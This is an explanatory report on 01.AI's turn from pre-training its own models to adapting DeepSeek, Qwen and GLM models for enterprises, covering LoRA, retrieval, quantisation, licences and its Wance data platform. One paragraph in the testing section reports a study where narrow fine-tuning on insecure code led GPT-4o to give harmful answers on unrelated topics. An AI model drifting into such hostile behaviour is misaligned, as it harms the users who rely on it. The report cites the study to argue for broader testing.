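# 01.AI's enterprise business: adapted open-weight models and data software

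## What 01.AI is and why it stopped training large models

01.AI is a Chinese artificial-intelligence company that Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and former head of Google China, founded in Beijing in 2023. In July 2026, it was selling customers a language model combined with software that organises their scattered data so that executives can query it. 01.AI adapted the model from one that another Chinese developer had trained and released for anyone to download. The model and software usually ran on the customer's own machines. According to The Next Web's *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*, the original models came from DeepSeek, Alibaba (the Qwen series) and Z.AI (the GLM series), and 01.AI had about 240 employees.

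Until early 2025, 01.AI trained its own large models, which was much more expensive than its current business, and investors valued it as a possible Chinese answer to OpenAI. Its new backers include state investors from the city of Hangzhou and its Linping district, which agreed in October 2026 to invest several hundred million yuan, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment worth hundreds of millions* (2026). Caijing's *杭州国资投资数亿元，李开复的零一万物加速冲刺IPO* (2026) adds that 01.AI will move its headquarters to Linping.

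### The basic terms

A language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text, a small piece at a time. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well.

Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of that process. It takes thousands of specialised chips (GPUs) and engineers who can keep them working together. The resulting model has general abilities, such as continuing a contract or a piece of computer code, but it has no information about a particular company's stock levels. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples to change how the model behaves, for instance so that it answers in the terms an insurer uses. It costs far less because someone else has already paid for the pre-training. Running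 the finished model to get answers is called inference, and it costs money for every question.

Some developers keep their weights private and sell access over the internet, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run under the terms of a licence. Lee and most of the press call such models "open source", although the training data often stays private. Open weights make on-premises deployment simple because the customer can run the model on machines it controls and keep its data on site. An agent is a model connected to tools and data so that it can carry out a task in several steps, such as finding an order, checking it against the contract and drafting a reply.

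### From Yi-34B to the staff transfer

Lee had worked at Apple, Microsoft and Google before turning to venture capital, and he kept running his investment firm, Sinovation Ventures, alongside the new company. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *IPO丨AI六小虎零一萬物謀明年香港上市* dates the founding to May 2023, while other accounts give March. Bloomberg's *AI pioneer Kai-Fu Lee builds US$1 bil startup in eight months* reports that Lee began assembling the team in March and started operations in June, which explains the difference.

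01.AI released its first model, Yi-34B, in November 2023 and published the weights. Lee chose its size, 34 billion parameters, so that it would run on reasonably affordable computers. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, ranked it first among pre-trained base models, ahead of Meta's Llama 2. Base models come straight from pre-training, so the ranking measured the skill that 01.AI later gave up. A funding round that included Alibaba's cloud unit valued the company at more than $1 billion. The technical report *Yi* (2024) covers data processing, model architecture, infrastructure, fine-tuning, and extensions for long texts and images.

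Lee planned to train larger models. Lin (2023) reported at the launch that 01.AI had already begun training one with a hundred billion parameters, and Lee told Bloomberg that he would measure his proprietary model against GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. He had stockpiled chips for this, partly with money borrowed from Sinovation. "We basically bet the farm," he said. Fortune (2024) reported that by May 2024 he was about to close the second part of a $250 million funding round.

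That same month 01.AI released a larger model, Yi-Large, and Lee began to change his mind. In a January 2025 interview with the Chinese outlet LatePost, translated in Wallstreetcn's *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025), he said that Yi-Large had turned out neither fast nor cheap, and that between May and June 2024 he dropped the plan for a still larger Yi-X-Large. The company focused instead on Yi-Lightning, which it launched in October 2024. Yi-Lightning is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text and so answers faster and at lower cost. Lee put its price at a thirtieth of GPT-4o's, OpenAI's model. It reached sixth place in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between competing answers (Zhang, 2025, *AI Unicorn 01.AI Launches WanZhi Large Model Platform to Drive DeepSeek Adoption*).

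Senior people were leaving by then. Huang Wenhao, the head of pre-training, went to ByteDance in August 2024, and another core member of the team left around the same time, according to *Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report…* (Wu and Lu, 2025).

The transfer to Alibaba took a few weeks. In mid-December 2024, 01.AI told its pre-training and infrastructure teams that it was reassigning them, Lee said in an interview published in English as KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*. By the end of the month, the pre-training staff had offers from Tongyi, Alibaba's model-building division, and Alibaba Cloud had taken in the infrastructure engineers. On 2 January 2025, the two companies announced a joint laboratory for industrial models.

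It is still unclear what Alibaba gave in return. TechNode's *01.AI refutes rumors of selling teams to Alibaba* (2025) relays a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr that both teams had been laid off in full, including the Silicon Valley group. Sources close to the matter told Wu and Lu that the companies had agreed a price for about 60 pre-training staff. Lee denied any sale. He told LatePost that most of the two teams would become Alibaba employees and that Alibaba was not acquiring company assets, but he declined to say whether it had paid anything else. Lee's account and the sources' account conflict less than they seem to, since a fee for taking on staff is not a purchase of assets. Lee also told KrASIA that 01.AI could not have sold its GPUs because it owned none and trained in the cloud, which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 stockpile.

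### DeepSeek-R1 and the turn to business customers

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, launched its V3 model in December 2024 (Zhou, *Alibaba launches new AI model that it says outperforms DeepSeek*). It released R1 on 20 January 2025, eighteen days after the joint laboratory was announced. Huxiu's *零一万物三周年内部讲话* (2026), an article on 01.AI's third anniversary, mentions that date alongside the staff transfer. R1 was an open-weight reasoning model that worked through a problem in writing before answering and showed the user its reasoning. DeepSeek said that it had trained R1 on less advanced chips and more cheaply than its Western rivals had trained their models.

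Lee told Bloomberg Television on 20 March that Chinese chief executives had returned from the new-year holiday wanting DeepSeek in their own companies. They found that the model was good but had no connection to their databases, he said in the interview, which 01.AI published as *彭博社对话李开复*. Three days earlier, 01.AI had launched Wanzhi, a platform for deploying and fine-tuning models and building agents, which supported DeepSeek and Qwen as well as Yi. Huxiu's *零一万物放弃基座模型预训练，全面转向政企AI定制化服务* (2026) says the company formally committed to business customers that same month. Shen Pengfei, a former Baidu cloud executive, then joined as a co-founder to run sales to companies and governments, according to KrASIA's *Baidu veteran Shen Pengfei joins Lee Kai-Fu at 01.AI as co-founder*.

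01.AI changed course more gradually than this sequence suggests. Lee told KrASIA that the company had shifted towards enterprise clients in the second half of 2024, and he agreed that they accounted for about 70% of that year's revenue.

### Lee's case against pre-training

Lee has made the argument in several interviews, emphasizing different parts each time. It starts with cost. He told LatePost that training very large models would cost $200–300 million a year for 5,000 to 10,000 chips. 01.AI's 2024 revenue was a little over 100 million yuan, about $14 million, so a year of training would have cost about 14 to 21 times its revenue. The $250 million round would have covered roughly one year.

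Lee also thought that each additional dollar bought less. He said that going from one chip to ten might yield the value of 9.5, while going from 100,000 to a million might yield the value of only 300,000. These figures illustrate his belief and are not measurements. Sun (2024) reported in December 2024, before R1's release, that Lee already saw scaling as less efficient than before, partly because data was running short.

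Lee says he asked himself how much 01.AI would have to raise to be first, and how likely that was (宋, 2026, *对话李开复*). He expected the market to shrink to very few firms. He told Bloomberg Television that in most markets the winner makes a great deal of money, the runner-up breaks even and the others die. In Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout* (2025), he named DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance as China's three survivors, leaving out his own company. The reason was scale, because he thought only "hundreds of millions of users" could justify a pre-trained model (The Decoder, *Kai-Fu Lee says OpenAI's Sam Altman "probably not sleeping well"*). LatePost put ByteDance's planned AI spending for 2025 at $7 billion, more than all the leading Chinese model start-ups had raised combined.

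A weaker model can still earn money while the best ones are expensive or unavailable, but few customers have a reason to pay for it once a stronger model is free to download. Lee argued that no company should keep pre-training models when its results no longer beat the open ones. He compared a foundation model to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Kernels had become a commodity, he said, but Microsoft still made a fortune from Windows. 01.AI would build the equivalent of Windows and use DeepSeek as the kernel.

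The whole argument fits into one comparison. Let C be the cost of staying at the front, p the chance of coming first, V the value of first place and W the value of any lower place. Pre-training is then worth its cost only if

pV + (1 − p)W > C.

Lee holds that C is very large for a start-up, that p is small, and that free models push W towards zero. His argument is weakest on V, the value of first place. If V is large enough, even a small p can justify the expense, and Lee gives no figure for V or p.

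### The smaller models

In January 2025 Lee applied this reasoning only to very large models. "We will still do pre-training," he told LatePost. 01.AI had kept small training and infrastructure teams and was working on Yi-Lightning-V2, but it would train nothing larger than Yi-Lightning. Alibaba, now both a partner and a rival, would build the very large "teacher" models, which label examples and generate synthetic text for training smaller ones.

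Lee said 01.AI would make "pragmatic choices" if open models ever matched Yi-Lightning on cost and performance, which he said they could not yet do. About ten weeks later, in March, he told the South China Morning Post that 01.AI had stopped training its own language models and made DeepSeek its main bet, as The Decoder reported. In an interview that month, published in Free Malaysia Today's *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to 3 months, says 01.AI founder* (2025), he said investing in proprietary models had become "courageous" for a start-up. Yi remained on Wanzhi's list of supported models, but Zhang's account of the Wanzhi launch does not mention Yi-Lightning-V2. By June 2026, Huxiu was describing 01.AI as having no base model of its own and depending on other developers' open releases for technical progress.

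Lee argued that 01.AI's old expertise was still useful, because only firms that had built language models knew how to tune them and run them fast. That is plausible, but most of the people who had built its models were at Alibaba by then.

### Whether 01.AI had already lost

Huxiu's *李开复为零一万物讲新故事* (2026), a sardonic commentary from July, tells the story differently. It recalls that Lee had called the combination of models, infrastructure and applications 01.AI's moat, then handed over most of the models and infrastructure before the applications had taken off. On this reading, the company fell behind and Lee, who had once recast Sinovation from an incubator into a technology investor, found it a new story. Low morale inside the company fits this account. At the worst point a third of the desks were empty, and almost nobody clapped when Lee presented the new strategy at a staff meeting.

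Semafor's *Chinese startup founded by AI pioneer eyes potential IPO* (2026) reports that Lee attributed the shift to the "DeepSeek moment" in July 2026, and The Next Web likewise says he conceded the race after DeepSeek's releases. These accounts treat two decisions as one, and the order they give is correct only for the smaller models, which Lee was still defending in early January and had given up by March. 01.AI told its staff of its decision on the very large models in mid-December and announced the laboratory on 2 January, before R1 came out on 20 January.

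Leaving early does not prove foresight, however. Lee is the only source for the claim that 01.AI made the decision in May and June 2024, and he said so seven months later, amid widespread rumours, although the launch of Yi-Lightning that October supports his account. 01.AI ranked sixth in Chatbot Arena that autumn, so it had not clearly lost on quality, but it could not compete financially. "We cannot afford to develop a teacher model ourselves," Lee told LatePost, and his critics agree with him on that point.

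Lee's argument fits less well with what happened to the start-ups that kept pre-training. Zhipu (now Z.AI) and MiniMax listed in early 2026 and each passed a valuation of 100 billion yuan, according to Huxiu's anniversary article. Moonshot was worth tens of billions of dollars by July. Lee had also doubted in March 2025 that the closed-model business could last, but Caijing puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, about fourteen times that of a year earlier. High valuations don't show that these companies are profitable, and Lee's three-firm market may still arrive. But by mid-2026 a start-up without a giant's user base could evidently still find investors for pre-training. It is harder to judge whether 01.AI could have done so, because it had raised money less often than its peers and, as 宋 notes, had taken in little outside capital.

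## How it adapts other developers' open-weight models

Lee told the Financial Times in a 2026 interview that 01.AI picks the right open model for the application and customises it for each customer. The Chinese summary he published with his November 2025 Bloomberg interview also mentions continued training, fine-tuning and the engineering needed for deployment. Neither interview covers dataset sizes, training methods or test results, so an account of the whole process has to combine 01.AI's statements with what suppliers of such software ordinarily do.

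| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Engineers compare DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models for the job | 01.AI |
| Continued training | The model learns from a large body of industry text | 01.AI names the step; details are general practice |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model learns from sample questions with good answers | 01.AI names fine-tuning; details are general practice |
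| Retrieval | Software finds relevant company documents and adds them to the question | 01.AI |
| Testing | Engineers run the model on the customer's own tasks | General practice |
| Compression | Engineers store the weights less precisely to save memory | General practice |
| Installation | The model goes onto the customer's machines | 01.AI |
| Replacement | A better model takes the old one's place | 01.AI states the policy; details are general practice |

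Few projects need every step. A customer who only wants staff to search its rulebook can do without any further training.

### Choosing the model

In March 2025 Lee was betting on DeepSeek, which he thought had the most momentum in China. By November he told Bloomberg that 01.AI was "agnostic" between DeepSeek and Qwen and would use whichever was best. At a product launch in July 2026, he said that customers used to ask him which model to pick a year or two earlier, but now there were too many models, the rankings kept changing, and customers neither wanted to spend time choosing nor were good at it. 01.AI offers to choose for them. 钛媒体's *李开复亮出“中国版Palantir”底牌* records his comparison with office computers, where a chief executive cares whether a PC is stable and useful and trusts the IT department to pick the chip and the memory.

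The customer's hardware often narrows the choice of model considerably, because the model has to fit on the customer's machines. The three families come in very different sizes. Some Qwen models run on a single chip, while DeepSeek's main models need at least a full server. Among the models that fit, a supplier would normally compare how well each handles the customer's language, long documents and calls to other software. Public rankings are a rough filter at best, because they measure general ability. A bank that wants its loan files checked learns more by testing the models on a few hundred of its own files.

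### Further training

Continued training carries on with the task of pre-training, predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), but on text from one industry, such as insurance policies or the maintenance manuals of power stations. It adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Supervised fine-tuning reduces the same quantity but usually counts only the tokens of the answer. Each example pairs an instruction with an answer that a person has written or approved, so the model learns to respond in that way. The two methods need very different amounts of data. A few thousand good examples can be enough for fine-tuning, whereas continued training usually takes many millions of tokens. Both are standard commercial features: Tencent Cloud's *Overview* of its TI-ONE platform lists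 them side by side, under the names "post-pretrain" and "supervised fine-tuning".

Continued training on one kind of text makes a model worse at others, so engineers usually mix in some general text to limit the damage. The expense makes most sense where the original model has seen little of the material, such as text in a less common language. A model with poor grammar in that language will write poorly whatever documents it is given. 智东西's *融资数亿元，零一万物要搬去DeepSeek大本营了* (2026) mentions that 01.AI is helping to develop AlemLLM, a Kazakh-language model, as part of a sovereign-AI project with Kazakhstan.

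Changing every weight of a large model is expensive, so many firms use a shortcut called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen, Wallis and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is and trains a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA.

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million weights. In a rank-16 adapter, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they contain 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many as W. Their product BA is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so the correction can change every weight in W, but only in 16 independent directions. Training normally starts with B set to zero, so W′ equals W and the model begins as its developer released it.

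LoRA mainly saves memory. A common training method needs about 16 bytes for each weight that changes: the weight itself, a more precise copy, its gradient (which way to move it) and two running averages of past gradients. Changing every weight in a model with 27 billion parameters therefore takes 432 GB. With LoRA, the original weights are frozen and take 54 GB at two bytes each. If the adapter adds 0.8% more weights, or about 0.2 billion, those take another 3.5 GB or so. The total is under 60 GB before the working data of the training run, which a single large chip can just about hold. This lower memory requirement explains how a company of about 240 people can customise models that were very expensive to develop. LoRA also lets several departments share one copy of the base model, each with its own small adapter.

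*LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) compared LoRA, which trains small adapters, with training all the weights of Llama and Qwen models. The adapters ranged from rank 1 to 512. LoRA performed as well as full training on small and medium-sized datasets, provided that the adapters covered all the layers of the network, but it fell behind when the data held more information than the adapters could store. LoRA is therefore better suited to the few thousand examples that one customer can supply than to continued training on a whole industry's text.

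### Retrieval, and when fine-tuning is worth the trouble

Even a capable general model hasn't been trained on the customer's contracts. Lee compares it to the top graduate of Tsinghua University, who is clever but knows nothing about the company and needs three to six months to adjust (智东西, *零一万物掏出4款企业AI产品，订单暴增5倍，李开复：我们和Palantir不一样*, 2026). Retrieval addresses this by giving the model the relevant documents with each question.

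The usual method begins before anyone asks anything. Software cuts the company's documents into passages, and a separate small model turns each passage into a list of numbers, or vector, that represents its meaning. When an employee asks a question, the software turns that into a vector q as well and looks for the passages d with the highest similarity,

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|),

which is close to 1 when two vectors point the same way. It then puts the best few passages into the prompt, the text that the model reads before answering. If the travel policy changes on Monday, someone replaces the document and the answers change the same day, with no training at all. The software can also show the source of an answer and leave out passages that the employee has no right to see. It does less well with a question such as which late deliveries threaten this quarter's revenue, since no single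 passage has the answer, and 01.AI uses an ontology for questions of that kind.

Experiments mostly favour retrieval over fine-tuning for teaching a model new facts. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia et al., 2024) tested small models on multiple-choice questions about events that happened after their training. Mistral 7B got 48% right unaided and 88% with retrieval. After fine-tuning on the same background text, it got only 50% right, or 59% when the training text included several paraphrases of each passage.

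A 2025 experiment helps explain the weak result for fine-tuning. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on encyclopedia passages, then asked it questions about them without showing the passages again. Training on the raw passages raised accuracy only from 32.7% to 33.5%. Accuracy reached 47.0% when the model first learned to write out useful implications of each passage and then trained on those too. The model evidently learns little from raw text alone, so a company that fine-tunes a model on its unprocessed document archive may get very little for its money.

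Lampinen, Chaudhry, Chan and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting more directly in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in the prompt or as training examples, then tested whether it could draw simple conclusions, such as reversing a comparison. The model was much more reliable when the facts were in the prompt. Here too, adding written-out inferences to the training examples narrowed the gap. Both experiments used short, clean texts, whereas a real archive has duplicates, scanned tables and several versions of the same contract. These problems make retrieval harder than in the tests, but they also make the training data worse.

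Fine-tuning works better when the customer wants to change the model's behaviour. In *LoRA Land* (2024), Zhao, Wang, Abidi and colleagues fine-tuned ten small open models on 31 tasks, many of them narrow ones such as classifying text or filling in a fixed format. On average, the tuned models scored 34 points higher than the untuned ones and 10 points higher than GPT-4. GPT-4 is old now, and a current model with a good prompt would close some of that gap. The pattern still makes sense, because examples convey unwritten conventions better than instructions do. Ten thousand correctly coded insurance claims, for instance, contain many such conventions.

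People sometimes also fine-tune to save money, because a tuned model no longer needs long instructions with every request. The saving can be smaller than expected. One reseller's page, *Qwen3.6 27B 模型介绍、API 接口 & 代码示例*, lists an input price of 0.0032 yuan per thousand tokens for Qwen3.6 27B. At that price, a company sending 100,000 requests a day, each with 2,000 tokens of instructions, would spend 640 yuan a day on the instructions, or about 234,000 yuan a year, which might pay for a few months of one engineer's time.

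It therefore makes sense to write a good prompt first, then add retrieval, and fine-tune only if the remaining errors are in how the model behaves. 01.AI sells customisation, so it has a commercial reason to do more than that, and customers would benefit from asking for the scores before and after each step.

### Testing and compression

Those scores are only useful if the test questions never appeared in the training examples. Engineers normally set aside a sample of the customer's real tasks at the start and run every candidate on it, including the unmodified original model. For retrieval, they separately check whether the software found the right passage, because even a well-tuned model will give a wrong answer if it is given the wrong contract.

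It also makes sense to test the model on tasks it was not trained for. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The tuned model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selection of questions unrelated to code, while the original model did not. One of Alibaba's open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, showed a weaker form of the same effect. No normal customer would supply such data on purpose, but a narrow set of examples can evidently shift a model's behaviour far outside their subject. A test made up only of insurance claims would miss such a shift.

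Once the model works, engineers often compress it. China Telecom's cloud service, ctyun, lists compression between evaluation and online serving in its own platform. The usual technique is quantisation, which rounds each weight w to a whole number q times a shared scale s, so that w ≈ s × q. For a block of weights between −0.8 and 0.8, 8 bits give 256 possible values about 0.006 apart, so rounding moves a weight by at most about 0.003. With 4 bits, the 16 possible values are about 0.11 apart, and the largest error is about 0.05. Rounding often does little harm because many small errors cancel out, though 4-bit versions can lose accuracy on difficult tasks. Engineers should therefore run the test set again after compression.

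Much of this work is available for free. Unsloth's *GLM 4.7 GGUF* is a compressed version of one of Z.AI's models and comes with a one-line command that runs it on a local machine. The command also starts a server that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so software written for one model can use another with few changes.

### Fitting the model into memory

To answer quickly, a server has to hold all of a model's weights in the memory of its chips. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 GB at one byte each, more than the 640 GB in a standard server with eight 80 GB chips. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only about 37 billion parameters for each token, but all 671 billion have to stay in memory because the next token may need different ones.

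| Model | Parameters | Bytes per weight | Memory for weights | 80 GB chips needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 1 | 671 GB | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 4-bit | 671 billion | 0.5 | 336 GB | 5 |
| Ring-1T | 1 trillion | 1 | 1,000 GB | 13 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 2 | 54 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 4-bit | 27 billion | 0.5 | 13.5 GB | 1 |

These are minimum figures. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, lists 1,200 GB for Ring-1T, a fifth more than the weights alone. At the same ratio, DeepSeek-R1 would need about 805 GB. The original version of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, has 96 GB of memory, so eight of them have 768 GB. That is enough to hold R1's weights, but it leaves less than 100 GB for everything else.

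Most of the remainder goes on the model's working notes about the text it has read so far, which engineers call the key-value cache. Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model, is a convenient example. It has 64 layers, but only 16 of them keep notes that grow with the length of the text. Each of those layers stores two vectors for each of four heads (parallel units that compare parts of the text). Assuming 256 numbers per vector and two bytes per number, every token takes

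16 × 2 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes.

The model accepts up to 256K (262,144) tokens of text, which would need about 17 GB of memory. Adding 54 GB for the weights brings the total to 71 GB, so one 80 GB chip can serve one user with a document of that length or ten users with documents a tenth as long. A hundred employees with long contracts would need more chips or a compressed model.

Model size therefore matters more to an on-premises customer than to one who rents access over the internet. According to 李炤锋's *国产大模型的黄仁勋变量* (2026), an eight-chip server with Nvidia's B300, a newer chip with far more memory, cost over 20 million yuan in China in November 2026. That was five times the price at the start of the year, and even buyers willing to pay could not find a steady supply. At the reseller's price for Qwen3.6-27B, 0.0195 yuan per thousand output tokens, 20 million yuan would buy about a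 trillion tokens. This comparison exaggerates the cost of running the model in-house, because a model that small does not need a B300 server. A company that buys its own machines is mainly paying to keep its data on site, and it has good reason to prefer the smallest model that passes the tests.

### Wanzhi and XCS

01.AI launched Wanzhi to package these steps for companies that could not manage them alone. In *China’s 01.AI Unveils Enterprise LLM Platform for Businesses Seeking to Use DeepSeek*, Lv (2025) reports that Lee had identified three obstacles: installing DeepSeek required particular chip configurations and security measures, businesses expected more from the applications than a bare model offered, and each company needed help with tuning. Lee told Bloomberg Television that when a friend, also a chief executive, asked his employees what they used DeepSeek for, they said fortune-telling.

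Besides its tools for deployment, fine-tuning and agents, the platform included web search and retrieval from a company's documents. 01.AI also sold it with hardware, at prices that Lee said were lower than those of its main competitors. By November 2025 the company had added 30 types of ready-made agents, which it called "super employees", for government, finance, industry, office work and sales. Customers could adapt them with the development tools supplied.

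In a press release of 7 July 2026, carried by Caijing, 01.AI described Wanzhi as its platform for managing "digital employees" and XCS as its platform for training and serving models. It placed Wance, its decision platform, above both. XCS seems to have taken over at least part of what Wanzhi offered at its launch, although the two may share much of their software.

Tencent Cloud and ctyun sell platforms in the same category as XCS, and their documentation gives a fair idea of what such a platform contains. The ctyun platform has separate modules for storing and labelling data, assigning chips to training jobs, comparing results, tracking versions, compressing models and deploying them. Version records matter a good deal in a bank, because when an answer turns out to be wrong six months later, someone has to find out which weights produced it. Training and serving on one system also helps,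 particularly on the customer's premises, because the examples used for fine-tuning are often as confidential as the customer's documents.

Large cloud companies offer the same functions, so owning such a platform does not set 01.AI apart. Lee said in July that the products could not be used out of the box, needed forward-deployed engineers and were unsuitable for small and medium-sized businesses.

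### Licences

01.AI can build a business on other companies' models because their licences impose few conditions. DeepSeek released R1, and Z.AI released GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.7, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. Alibaba released the open Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, which is similar but also grants rights to relevant patents and requires users to mark the files they have changed. Under either licence, 01.AI may charge for an adapted model and keep its changes secret.

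Licence terms can vary within a model family, so an engineer has to check each version. DeepSeek first published V3's weights under its own licence, which prohibited military use, among other things, and switched to the MIT licence with the March 2025 update. Alibaba's licence for Qwen2.5-72B requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users to ask for permission, though very few of 01.AI's customers would come near that number.

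Both standard licences also disclaim any warranty. If a model gives an insurer bad answers, the insurer has no claim against DeepSeek and must rely on its contract with 01.AI, which takes on that responsibility. This is probably one reason a company would pay 01.AI for a model it could download.

### What happens if the suppliers stop

A licence covers only the weights that a developer has already released. Huxiu concluded in June 2026 that dependence on other developers' models had left 01.AI with less protection against competitors.

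Lee's reply is that it makes little difference which of China's top ten models one uses, a view given in the headline of a July 2026 interview, *对话李开复*. In November 2025 he told Bloomberg that 01.AI was in a position "not so dissimilar from Nvidia", which also does not care which model company wins, although he admitted that Nvidia's position was much better. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because 01.AI relies on models that developers choose to give away. If every developer closed its models, 01.AI would have to find a new source, while Nvidia would still sell developers the chips they need.

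He has a point, though, about the number of suppliers. vLLM's list of supported models covers 25 providers, including Moonshot, MiniMax, Tencent, Baidu and Xiaomi in China, and OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral elsewhere. Some of them make specialised models that would be no use to 01.AI, but it could clearly survive losing any one supplier. Suppliers also cannot take back weights that a customer has already installed. Those weights would keep working as before, but would fall about a month further behind for every month without a new release.

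Replacing a model is harder than the word "interchangeable" implies. The documents, the retrieval index and the connections to other software can mostly stay. A LoRA adapter can't, because it consists of corrections to one particular set of weights. Engineers have to train a new one from the saved examples, rewrite prompts that were tailored to the old model, and run all the tests again. Replacement may be quick for a customer that uses only retrieval. It gets harder the more 01.AI has customised the model, and Lee says customisation is what makes his company valuable. The examples and the test set can be reused, so they are worth more over time than the tuned weights, and a careful customer would make sure that it owns them. Customers are likely to replace models often in any case, as prices fall. Lee said in July that the cost of using a model of a given ability had fallen 175-fold.

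A more serious problem is that developers can withhold their best models while still releasing good ones. Alibaba offered Qwen2.5-Max and the later Qwen3-Max, its largest models at the time, only as online services, and published the weights of smaller ones. ByteDance has released some open models but kept its main Doubao models closed. Of the three companies that Lee expected to survive in China, only DeepSeek had regularly released the weights of its strongest model. Lee argued to Bloomberg that Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu would keep paying for AI because it was fundamental to their core businesses. That is a good reason to expect them to keep training models, but a weaker reason to expect them to publish the best ones, particularly when they have their own cloud services to sell.

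Having many suppliers doesn't help 01.AI much if they all face the same difficulty. In November 2026, 李炤锋 interviewed researchers at Chinese developers about the shortage of advanced chips. The largest companies still had enough in reserve for their current work. A researcher at an independent developer said that securing one or two servers for an experiment could take half a day, and that a failed big training run would delay the whole schedule. New American rules on advanced chips in some overseas data centres had just taken effect, and Anthropic and OpenAI had made it harder to train other models on their outputs. Earlier in the year, Lee told the Financial Times that the gap between Chinese and American models fluctuated around a rough midpoint of six months. If the chip shortage widens that gap, all the Chinese models available to 01.AI will fall further behind American ones at the same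 time.

01.AI could then use American or European open models, which would also suit some of the foreign buyers who distrust Chinese ones. It could also pay a Chinese developer for the right to install a closed model on customers' machines, but that would add a cost 01.AI has so far avoided. Lee told Bloomberg that building on open models was cheap because they were "basically free".

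## How its software organises a company's scattered data

A chief executive who asks which large customer may leave this quarter needs facts from several systems. The accounting software has the unpaid invoices and the sales software has the renewal date, but the complaint that explains both may exist only in a chat group or meeting notes. 01.AI used this question, among others, to introduce its decision platform, Wance, in a July 2026 launch text carried by Caijing. The company contrasted Wance with tools that each do part of the job: reporting software shows what happened, a chat interface gives the value of one indicator, and document retrieval finds the relevant file.

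Names rarely match across these systems. 王 (2026), in *AI这只手Palantir造了二十年*, describes a customer who appears as a limited company in the sales software, a joint-stock company in the ERP system (which handles purchasing, production and accounts) and a group in the warehouse system. Departments can also define "customer" differently, so marketing and finance can each bring a correct report to the same meeting and still disagree on the total.

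Some of what a company's data means is not recorded in the data. In *The knowledge layer for enterprise AI*, Barrasa gives the example of a database that records "status = 2". The analyst who uses it every day knows that 2 stands for "suspended pending review", but an agent reading the table has only the number. Barrasa works for Neo4j, which sells graph databases, though people who have taken over an old spreadsheet may recognise the problem too.

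Records also contradict each other. According to 智东西, 01.AI gave the example of a deal that the sales software lists as 80% likely to close. But meeting records show that the customer's decision-maker never attended and that the delivery terms differed in each of three meetings. The delivery team has also reserved nobody for the work.

### Wance's four parts

Lee compares the parts of Wance, which 01.AI calls TrueNorth in English, to a brain, a map, a satellite navigation system and an operating system. The brain is a language model, which interprets questions and reasons about the answers. The map is the ontology, a formal description of a company's objects, the relations between them and the actions allowed on them. Lee told Huxiu in June 2026 that the ontology covers who reports to whom, who decides what, and how the organisation changes when a vice-president leaves. He said this information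 had previously existed only in people's heads, in meetings and in Excel files.

The live context is the current state of deals, approvals and events. An ontology can include the rule that every contract above a certain value needs the finance director's approval, but only the live context shows that a particular contract has been waiting for that approval since Tuesday.

The operating system turns a judgment into action. In the launch text, 01.AI listed its functions as scheduling tasks, coordinating agents, connecting to other software, checking actions in a sandbox, passing on permissions and recording what happened. A sandbox is an isolated copy of a system where mistakes do no harm. Passing on permissions presumably means that an agent may see and do only what the person it works for may. 澎湃新闻's *李开复：AI迈入决策时代，一号位主导推进AI将改善经营业绩表现* (2026) also lists permission control and action records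 among the operating system's functions.

Two pieces of software, which 01.AI calls engines, connect these parts. One takes in the data the company produces each day. According to 智东西, it extracts facts, aligns, checks and attributes them, and then compiles them into what 01.AI calls "decision-grade facts". The Chinese word for the attribution step, *guiyin*, usually means finding causes. That is much harder than the other steps, because a database can show that complaints rose before orders fell without showing that one caused the other.

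The other engine compares the company's position with its targets every day, sends several agents to work on the gaps and produces recommendations. The results of any action go back into the live context. According to 钛媒体, Lee uses several agents because he thinks a single model tends to settle on a direction early and then search for evidence to support it.

*李开复携“一号位AI”进场，企业关系型Agent帮老板改善财报* (李, 2026) explains that customers can install 01.AI's platforms separately, but that the applications for executives do not run without Wance. It is less clear how finished Wance was at its launch. 智东西 reported on 7 July that 01.AI had released it, while the company that day described it as "about to launch". The English product page, *TrueNorth Enterprise AI Decision Hub*, describes the product's purpose but gives no technical specifications or test results.

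### What an ontology is

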